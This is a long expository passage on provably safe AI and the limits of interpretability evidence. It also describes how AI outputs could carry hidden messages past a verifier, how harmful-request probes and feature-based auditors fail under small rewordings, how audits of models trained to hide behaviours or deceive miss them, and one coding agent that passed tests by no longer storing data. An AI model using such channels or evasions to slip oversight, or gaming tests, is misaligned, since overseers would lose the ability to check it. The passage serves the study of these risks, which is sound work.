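Dickson's main objection is that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, where the guarantee was that the onboard software would run as designed. Nobody proved that the spacecraft would land, or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. He also argues that predictions about the physical world need detailed data on its starting conditions, which nobody is likely to have.

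Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it. Its supporters would still have to convince him that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each danger would or would not happen. He also points out that part of reality is unknown, so nobody could include it in a model.

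Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but replies that a model only needs to be conservative. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact figure, and that is enough for many safety properties. This also answers much of the point about starting conditions, since a model can allow for a range of them.

One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the engineers replaced it with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. The example shows that a crude model can be useful, but not that it can support a guarantee. As Ammann notes, nobody has proved a limit on the springs' error. A small error only loses the robot a point, but it may mean that a proof relying on the springs no longer applies.

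Ammann's example from biology comes closer to supporting the argument. Dickson had said that only a simulation of an entire body, down to its molecules, could show whether a virus is dangerous. Ammann proposes comparing each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. Because the test is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It still requires a very large number of smaller simulations in place of the impossible one, and Ammann says that the wider defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only infection, and a protein can harm people in other ways.

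In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such conservative models could be both correct and informative enough to be useful. His objection is too sweeping, because Murray's certifier for rounding errors has both qualities. But nobody has shown how to build a model with both for something as complicated as a city's traffic.

### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, people would still have to define harm. Critics expect that a written specification would not fully capture what people mean by safety, and a powerful AI system might find outputs that satisfy the specification but defeat its purpose. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich also argues that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a proof would require a perfect account of everything the modellers do not know.

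Ammann replies that a specification does not have to capture everything people value. It can list conditions to avoid, such as an overloaded power line, and engineers can specify separately how well the system should perform. In some designs, the verifier only has to show that a backup controller could still recover the situation. Outsiders can also read and dispute a written specification, whereas it is hard to tell how written principles used in training will affect a model's behaviour.

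Formal verification works best where the dangers are inside the system. A programmer can specify that a program never writes outside its own memory. Specifying that it never damages any other computer is much harder, because an ordinary-looking request might trigger an undiscovered bug in a remote server. The specification would have to describe that server, including the bug.

The dispute about DNA shows how supporters sometimes deal with this difficulty. In a paper on provably safe AI, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed formal safeguards for machines that manufacture DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took them to mean that a machine should prove each sequence safe for humans, which he thought would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's post, that they had meant something much simpler. A body such as a biosafety board would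 list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. That is realistic to prove, but the board must then decide which sequences are harmful, and the proof cannot correct the board's mistakes.

Harm can also come through the people who read the AI system's output, and this harm is hard to specify too. An output could meet every physical requirement and still contain a hidden message (steganography). Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If k answers are acceptable, the choice among them can convey log₂ k bits. A grid schedule with 100 free yes-or-no choices can carry 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text. Engineers could reduce this by asking for the cheapest schedule and fixing a rule for ties, but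 then someone has to prove that no cheaper schedule exists. Another commenter pointed out that the time an AI system takes to answer could also carry information.

Ammann considers natural language too open for a formal definition of safety and does not recommend the approach for chatbots. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless there are enough people for their behaviour to average out.

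### Finding the proofs

Hatfield-Dodds argues that nobody can reason formally about a large neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but neither proposes to verify the weights. The gatekeeper examines what the AI system produces. Omohundro would have the system supply a proof with each solution, because checking a proof is simple and takes little computation, even when finding it was hard.

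Supporters also predicted that proofs would become easier to find, and they have. In early 2025, Ammann noted that AI provers had gone from solving 26% to 63% of miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, in a year. By October 2026, OpenAI could release 722 mathematics papers at once. Three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error, and according to Xena, none of the three came with Lean code.

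Software verification has changed just as quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work also exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs cover the compiled code that actually runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. By comparison, a single proof about the seL4 kernel had taken 3.5 person-years.

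The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average nearly 1.5 million lines per library, more than anyone will ever read. Nobody needs to read them if the proof checker is sound, but the July fault in Lean's kernel shows that this too is an assumption. People do need to read the statements that Claude proved and the description of the processor on which those statements depend.

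Making proofs easier to produce therefore does not help establish the first two premises. A proof checker can identify an invalid step within seconds, and the AI system can then try again, which is one reason progress has been so fast. No comparable program can detect that a world model has left out the aircraft's shadow, or that a specification omits something its users need. Dickson expected this. He accepted that AI would help with proving but wrote that "many of the greatest challenges arise earlier in the process", in modelling and specification.

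Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for the verification firm Runtime Verification, take a similar view in *The proof is in the spec*. They describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise the code of one of the company's products. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news but say it does not establish that the code is correct. In their view, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their firm sells work on these, so it has an interest in the claim, but the libcrux errors support it.

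Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The modified database passed every test, and it would also have passed formal verification if the specification had covered only what the tests covered.

AI can help with models and specifications as well as proofs. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and look for cases that would surprise its authors. As proving becomes less work, it also becomes practical to test a specification by breaking the program on purpose. But Ammann does not want AI to write the models unaided, because its mistakes, or its own aims, could become part of the guarantee. People still have to review the models, and for a physical system someone also has to take measurements.

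### From a proven limit to a real one

Dickson doubts that proofs about the physical world could hold for more than short periods. He also accuses supporters of promising failure rates of zero, and says he would find their claims much more reasonable if they spoke of rough estimates. Ammann denies promising zero. A proven limit of 1% on the failure rate falls between certainty and a rough estimate, though it is still relative to the model.

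She thinks short periods may be enough. Operators could approve an AI system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. The black-box Simplex design of Mehmood and colleagues checks only a step or two ahead to confirm that recovery is still possible.

How far this helps depends on the kind of proof. If each check proves outright that recovery remains possible, the checks can continue indefinitely and the system stays safe for as long as the model is right. If each check only limits the probability of disaster, the limits add up. Suppose a system gets a new guarantee every minute that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the guarantees together allow a risk of up to 53% a year. Each guarantee would have to be about fifty times stricter to keep the yearly limit below 1%.

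Some AI outputs also have no backup safeguard. An aircraft can brake, but nobody can recall a dangerous design once an AI system has published it, so the check before publishing such outputs has to be sufficient by itself.

Supporters would also add a runtime monitor. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but a weak argument against combining the two methods, because the guarantee depends on a model that may turn out to be wrong.

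Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a machine is the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but concedes that people would also need to trust the hardware. More than a year later, her programme still lists this as an open problem.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, an £18 million effort to train AI systems to use them, and demonstrations in the physical world. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding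 to work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

ARIA then dropped the training effort shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to the tools instead. In 2026, ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and moved the demonstrations to cybersecurity. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

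The programme had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. It now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by securing software. ARIA gives two reasons for this second change. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

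Neither reason is that the world models failed, so the change is little evidence about who was right. But it will probably leave the question open for longer. The cancelled round would have tested the models in the physical world, where the critics' doubts are strongest, while in cybersecurity the system and much of its environment are software.

The programme has so far produced more theory and tools than finished systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on languages for describing uncertain systems, some of it complete and some under way. One of the physical projects continued. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes mathematically, and is now developing applications with industrial partners.

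ARIA expects to give three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each through its new £20 million cybersecurity call. The teams will build software components whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, with the assumptions and expected attackers clearly stated. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, a separate team will attack each component. ARIA has a precedent in HACMS, an American defence project in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, among them a crewed helicopter. ARIA acknowledges in the call that attackers have other ways in, and says that these require several layers of defence.

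In the revised thesis, Ammann locates the remaining risk in the specifications and the assumptions around them. As proving gets easier, Ammann writes, trust concentrates there, and people have to examine both with particular care. Ammann also leaves open how much the programme can gain from AI, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are.

### What both sides accept

Both sides want to use AI to write more verified software. They also favour runtime monitors and agree that formal methods should be one safety measure among several. Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds agree that proofs about the weights of large models are infeasible.

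Omohundro and Hatfield-Dodds disagree about how much this achieves. Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, because a powerful AI will find any weakness in the system, so any adequate defence must use proofs. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the tasks machine learning does best, which leaves risks that verified tools do not address. He also doubts that people can keep AI systems as mere tools, because anyone can ask a tool which action to take next, carry out the answer automatically, and repeat.

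His strongest objection, in his comment on Ammann's post, is that supporters switch between different versions of the proposal. They describe closed, well-understood systems when arguing that it is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees for advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. Ammann replies that many narrow applications, such as power grids, supply chains and secure hardware, could together cover a wide range of uses. Another commenter rightly asked what fraction of economically valuable work that would be, and there is no good estimate yet.

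Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA-funded projects should serve as tests. Most of the tests now planned are of software, which Hatfield-Dodds already favoured verifying.

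## What interpretability evidence establishes

Proofs about a large model's weights are out of reach, so interpretability researchers study the model's internals by experiment. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of the field, tries to explain how a network's internal computations turn an input into an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of this branch, describes false confidence as perhaps its most insidious risk. People may believe a model is safe because researchers have analysed some of its mechanisms, while the dangerous behaviour comes from parts nobody examined.

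### Plausible, faithful and complete explanations

An explanation can be faithful to the model's computation, plausible (people find it sensible) or complete (it leaves out nothing that matters to the behaviour in question). Evidence for one of these properties is often weak evidence for the others.

Chakraborty and colleagues' taxiing network sometimes followed a side marking instead of the runway centreline. An engineer might explain such a network by saying that it finds the centreline and measures how far away it is. That explanation is plausible, because a pilot would do the same, and it may be faithful on an ordinary stretch of runway, but it would be incomplete in the situation where the aircraft steered off.

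### Scores for parts of the input

Input attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel, a score for its influence on the output. The scores are often displayed as a heat map. Even a reassuring map, such as one with a bright centreline, does not show how the network combines the pixels, and the scores may not show how the output would respond to a small change in the input.

Many attribution methods guarantee that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a reference output. (The literature calls this "completeness", in a different sense from the one above.) Take a model with a single input x, and compare x = 1 with a reference of x = 0. The functions

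f(x) = x  and  g(x) = 3x − 2x²

both rise from 0 to 1 between these points, so the input gets a score of 1 in either case. Yet at x = 1 a small increase in x raises f and lowers g.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are linear and complete in this sense. For any score a feature receives and any response to small changes in that feature, some model has both. A test that infers the response from the score alone can therefore do no better than guessing. The theorem is about what is possible across a wide range of models. Attribution may still be informative about a particular model, but someone has to check that by changing the input.

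*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in Lean that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when two features carry almost the same information and equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. For example, one network may rely on the left edge of a painted line and another on the right. A ranking that is faithful to each network must order the edges differently for each, so it is not stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete.

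Wu and colleagues avoided the problem with f and g in their pixel study by checking changes to the input directly, so each explanation is faithful in a precise sense to how the output depends on the pixels.

### Probes for harmful requests

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could probably recover the time of day from the activations of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, since images are darker in the evening, even if the time had no effect on the steering.

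Probes need little computation, which makes them attractive for detecting harmful requests, but they often do much worse on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data. On other data, their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of what makes a request harmful.

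Other studies had more mixed results. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) combined probes for several kinds of harm into one and tested it on 100 harmful prompts and 100 school mathematics problems from new sources. The probe classified both groups well in the middle layers of a Llama model, but in a Qwen model it labelled many of the harmful prompts as safe.

The probes in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) scored at least 0.75 on categories of harm left out of their training, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Replacing words with synonyms lowered their scores by only 0.7 percentage points, but a stronger attack that searched for the most damaging small changes lowered them by 50.6 points on average. In one test, a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.995, so a probe could do well there without detecting harm. A model might also represent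 a request as harmful and still carry it out, so detecting harmful input, as the paper's full title states, "does not validate behavioural safety".

### Sparse autoencoders and the features they find

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

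x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where x is the list of activations, each d is the direction of one feature, and nearly all the strengths z are zero. Researchers, or other AI models, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

A good label makes a feature plausible but does not show that the model computes with that feature, because the same activations can be split into features in many ways, just as 12 can be 7 + 5 or 9 + 3. Barez and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct a model's activations by a different method from the one the model uses to produce them.

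In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from features they had chosen. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 features. Some features were much rarer than others, as in real models. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

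Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B by comparing ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts were kept at, or close to, their random starting values. These versions scored almost as well as the ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well the labels fitted and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. Good scores on these tests are therefore not enough to establish that the features are the model's own. The results do not show that trained features are meaningless, because one version still let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting position.

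Even a feature that matches a concept almost perfectly on familiar data can fail on other data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one feature scored 0.99 on a classification task with familiar data and 0.64 when the data changed. Removing features that seemed irrelevant to a task helped the classifiers a little, but most of the loss remained.

### When the explanation is about a stand-in

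Researchers often replace part of a model with a sparse autoencoder or a similar network and then trace the computation through the replacement. Any mechanism they find belongs to the replacement, and the original may lack it or have others that the replacement doesn't capture.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which a safety auditor checks requests by looking at the strongest features. For a request about growing a pathogen culture, these features concern pathogens, so the auditor blocks it. When the wording is changed slightly, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

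They measured this effect by counting how many of the 20 strongest features remained in the top 20 after a paraphrase. In GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 11 on average, and rephrasing the whole sentence only about 5. For an autoencoder on the newer Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 18 and 14.

These changes do not by themselves show that the stand-in is unfaithful, because the model may also treat the two sentences differently. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. A stable stand-in could also be useless, as it would be if it always displayed the same harmless features.

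Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness directly. They consider a whole region of activations around a sentence and its paraphrases, and use a verifier to find a limit δ such that

|original(h) − stand-in(h)| ≤ δ  for every h in the region.

By training the stand-in with this limit in mind, they reduced δ by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive every paraphrase, which they attribute to GPT-2's own fragility. Their method bounds the error one layer at a time. Chaining the layers together would require guarantees over larger regions, about five times larger at the layer they retrained.

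A small δ would still not make the explanation complete. Ladner and Althoff point out that a stand-in with too few features may never represent an unsafe feature, so an auditor could not see it.

### Circuits that are sufficient but not complete

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. To test this, they replace the activity of the rest of the network with fixed values, such as zeros or averages. If the behaviour remains, the circuit is sufficient to produce it.

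A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows why this is not enough. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and six components that compute

x₂,  x₁,  x₁,  x₁ ⊕ x₂,  x₁ ⊕ x₂  and  x₂ ⊕ x₂,

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are equal. The network then combines all six with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. The first component alone gives this output. So do the second and fourth together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. These two circuits have no component in common, yet each is sufficient, and a researcher who found one might never look for the other.

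Larger networks can also have backup pathways. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a safety report concludes that engineers have completely removed the circuit for deceptive behaviour, but a backup pathway emerged after the removal.

Circuits can also stop matching the network on inputs very close to those used to find them. Hadad and colleagues first looked for circuits in a taxiing network by the usual method, checking candidates on sample images. They then used a verifier to compare each circuit with the full network under all small changes to those images. Only 9.5% of the circuits stayed within the permitted error, compared with 19.2% to 46.5% for three other image networks.

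When Hadad and colleagues used the verifier during the search, every circuit passed. The taxiing circuits grew only slightly, from an average of 5.8 image filters to 6.8, but finding one took three minutes instead of a hundredth of a second. The certificate makes the claim of faithfulness exact by guaranteeing that the circuit and the network give nearly the same output for every image in a stated neighbourhood. A shadow across the runway would probably fall outside that neighbourhood. The method also depends on verifiers that cannot yet handle the largest models.

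### Three explanations of the same networks

Small networks that learn group operations show that even careful explanations can be incomplete. In a typical task, the network receives two ways of rearranging five objects and has to compute the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements and therefore 14,400 possible pairs, few enough for researchers to check the network's answer to every one.

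In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. They confirmed their understanding by switching off parts of the networks. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposed instead that the networks sort the rearrangements into families called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place.

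In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier explanations correctly described individual neurons but not how they work together. In their account, the neurons correspond to pairs of points from a symmetrical set, and each rearrangement of the objects shuffles these points. This explains the patterns both earlier studies noticed.

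The interventions used to support the coset explanation could not establish that it was correct. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated them on a network for which they knew the explanation could not hold, and the results still appeared to support it. They conclude that such interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but are weaker evidence for one. Their own explanation is also limited, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

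*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* warned researchers to treat proposed mechanisms as theories until thoroughly tested. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that several explanations can fit all the evidence. These networks have a single hidden layer and perform a task that mathematicians understand completely, whereas researchers have far less to check an explanation against in a language model.

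### From "none found" to "none exists"

Researchers can show that a model contains a dangerous mechanism by finding it and confirming that it causes harm, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model has none. The mechanism may be absent, it may be in a part of the model they did not examine, or their tools may have missed it.

Barez and colleagues illustrate this with an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. Suppose, in addition, that 10% of models like this one contain a dangerous mechanism, and that researchers who look in the right place recognise it 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the mechanism. The researchers find it in 100 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 of them. The other 73 pass, along with the 900 harmless models, so the probability that a model which passes is dangerous is

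73 / 973 ≈ 7.5%.

If the prior probability is p, coverage is c and the detection rate is d, the probability after a null result is p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd).

| Coverage | Detection where researchers look | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 50% | 5.5% |

Finding nothing in a search of 30% of the model therefore lowers the probability that it is dangerous by only a quarter. Even finding nothing in a search of the whole model leaves a probability of 1.1%, because the tools miss one mechanism in ten. The result also depends on the prior, for which there is rarely good evidence. If half of all such models were dangerous, the 30% search would lower the probability only from 50% to 42%.

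The calculation assumes that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model. Researchers usually start with the parts that are easiest to understand, and a dangerous mechanism may be elsewhere. If there were only a 10% chance that it lay in the 30% they examined, a null result would leave the probability that it exists at 9.2%. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to worry about this, since the autoencoders missed mainly the rare features, and a mechanism that operates only in unusual circumstances would be rare too.

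The calculation also assumes that the method never raises a false alarm. If it flagged 10% of the harmless models and still flagged 27% of the dangerous ones, only 810 harmless models would pass, and the probability that a model is dangerous after a null result would be 8.3%.

Coverage is hard to measure, and the share of variation in a model's activations that an autoencoder explains can greatly overstate it. An autoencoder could explain 71% of the variation but recover only 8% of the model's features. With 90% detection, taking coverage to be 71% would reduce the 10% probability to 3.9%, when the correct figure, based on 8% coverage, is 9.3%.

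Barez and colleagues propose measuring behavioural coverage, the share of prompts on which changing the identified components has a meaningful effect. This shows how much of a known behaviour an explanation accounts for, but the calculation requires the share of a model that researchers have searched for unknown behaviours.

Examining every feature on a list may not help if the list leaves out relevant ones. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a safety team studies the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. A feature outside that list, with a harmless label, could still contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the search covered, for example that researchers found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution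 scores. If researchers searched a stand-in for the model, they should report that too.

### Measuring detection with planted behaviours

One way to estimate coverage and detection together is to plant a dangerous behaviour in a model and see whether auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

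The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the most useful tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, without using the target's internals.

Tools that examine or change a model's internal activity were less useful overall. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models, and a technique meant to steer models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

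Part of the problem was how the agent used the tools. Some tools produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, but the agent ignored that evidence, could not separate it from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

If we put the best success rate into the formula in place of cd, an audit that finds nothing would reduce a 10% probability to 4.5%. Even this is optimistic, because the agent counted as successful if any of its ten guesses was right, whereas a real auditor would not know which guess to believe. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results with planted behaviours can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

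Examining a model's internals has sometimes revealed what ordinary tests miss. Barez and colleagues cite work in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used models' activations to detect deceptive behaviour in "sleeper agents", models whose deception standard evaluations do not reveal. A tool can therefore be well worth using to flag problems, even if a negative result establishes little. How much weight a negative result should carry in a safety case depends on the other evidence.

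### Turning explanations into proofs

The most rigorous reply to these doubts is to require that an explanation support a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is. Researchers who understand the network should be able to prove something similar with much less computation. They must assume that any part they do not understand behaves in the worst possible way.

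Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, then copy the number with the most. The researchers used this explanation to write proofs of different lengths.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
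|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the network's main pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is shorter still, but the explanation is not faithful enough to support a good bound.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the same test to the group-operation networks. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculated the margin by which it scores the right answer above any other. If this margin is larger than the greatest possible difference between the idealised network and the real one, the real network must also give the right answer. Using their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time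 it took to run every input. Using the coset explanation, they proved nothing about any of the networks. This shows how much the coset explanation left unspecified, but not that it is false, because the proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

These are bounds on average accuracy, not safety. The four-number task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a proven accuracy of 95.31% allows the network to be wrong in any way on almost 790,000 of them. The method can use any measure that researchers can define formally, so applying it to harm would require a formal definition of harm.

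The main technical obstacle is that errors build up from layer to layer. Suppose that an explanation is wrong by at most 0.01 at each of 12 layers, and that each layer can double any error it receives. The worst-case error at the end is

0.01 × (2¹² − 1) ≈ 41.

The real error may be tiny, but without knowing how the errors combine, nobody can prove it.

Researchers also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. In experiments on a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for individual layers of one type, but the errors for the whole model were so large that the bound was meaningless.

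In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to control such errors with renormalisation. Physicists use this set of methods to describe a system at a coarse scale while accounting for the effect of the details they leave out. Interpretability researchers also have to choose a scale. An autoencoder with a small dictionary may find a single feature for scientists, while one with a larger dictionary splits it into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

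Greenspan and colleagues want to find the scales at which a network itself organises information, and then to bound how much the finer details could change its behaviour. Where they cannot get guarantees, they would settle for diagnostics that show when it is reasonable to ignore those details. A bound on the details' effect would make a null result considerably stronger, because it would limit how much the unexamined part of a model could affect its behaviour. The programme is still a research agenda and does not provide such a bound for any deployed model.

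## Trusting a guarantee beyond what it covers

Until researchers can limit what the unexamined parts of a model might do, anyone who relies on an interpretability result has to judge what it covers. People who rely on a proof must do the same, because they can overestimate what it covers even when it is correct and its assumptions hold.

### Measuring over-reliance

People over-rely on a system or guarantee when they accept wrong outputs more often than the evidence warrants, or accept claims the evidence does not support. They under-rely when they reject correct outputs or well-supported claims. Their reliance is appropriate when they accept and reject outputs and claims as accurately as the evidence allows.

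Suppose a pilot supervises 1,000 runs of the taxiing aircraft, and the network misjudges the position in 50 of them. The pilot takes over in 20 of those 50, and in 95 of the 950 runs in which the network was right. The pilot has accepted 60% of the wrong outputs and rejected 10% of the correct ones. Both figures are needed, because a pilot who never took over would reject no correct outputs but accept every wrong one. Some errors cannot be seen from the cockpit. If this was true of 10 of the 30 errors the pilot missed, only the other 20 count as over-reliance.

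For numerical advice, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, use two measures. Let m be a model's prediction, u₁ a person's estimate before seeing it and u₂ the estimate afterwards. Then

deviation = |m − u₂|  and  weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who values a flat at $800,000, sees a model's prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has a deviation of $100,000 from the prediction and a weight of advice of 0.75. A high weight is sensible if the model is usually more accurate than the person, so researchers also need cases in which they know the model is wrong.

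Researchers could test for over-reliance on a guarantee by describing several situations and asking people which ones it covers. For the taxiing proof, one situation could be a shadow across the runway, which the proof does not cover. Anyone who thought it did would be over-relying on the proof, and the test could show this before the aircraft moved.

Misreading a guarantee's scope is one form of over-reliance. People can also understand a guarantee correctly and still relax their own checks more than it justifies. And an organisation can drop other safeguards because it has a proof or a safety case, even if none of its staff could say when anyone decided they were unnecessary.

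### The fine print on seL4

Murray and van Oorschot compare the assumptions behind a security proof to the fine print of an insurance policy. A customer who has not read the fine print may discover after a disaster that the policy does not cover it. Likewise, a security proof does not rule out attacks that its model leaves out.

Murray and van Oorschot's main example is the seL4 kernel. On 19 February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "bug free". The second result in a search for "seL4 proofs" was an FAQ page that explains why the proofs don't guarantee any of these things. The count is rough, since it may include pages that deny these claims. But it fits Murray and van Oorschot's view that many people take "proved secure" to mean secure against every possible attack. Specialists usually mean secure against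 an attacker with stated abilities.

Specialists' language adds to the confusion. One paper on seL4 described its theorem as providing "guarantees on information flow" and also as "not an iron-clad" statement about security. Both descriptions are accurate, because the guarantee holds only where the model matches the machine, but a reader who sees just the first will think the theorem covers more than it does.

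Most people can't realistically read the theorem itself instead. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported that he needed about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem, and what it claimed about the system, well enough to give two lectures on it. Murray and van Oorschot add that non-experts cannot check the assumptions, and that experts may not see doing so as their responsibility. They also point out that nobody describes a bridge as "proved", even though civil engineers use mathematics in much the same way as verification specialists.

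### The VIPER microprocessor

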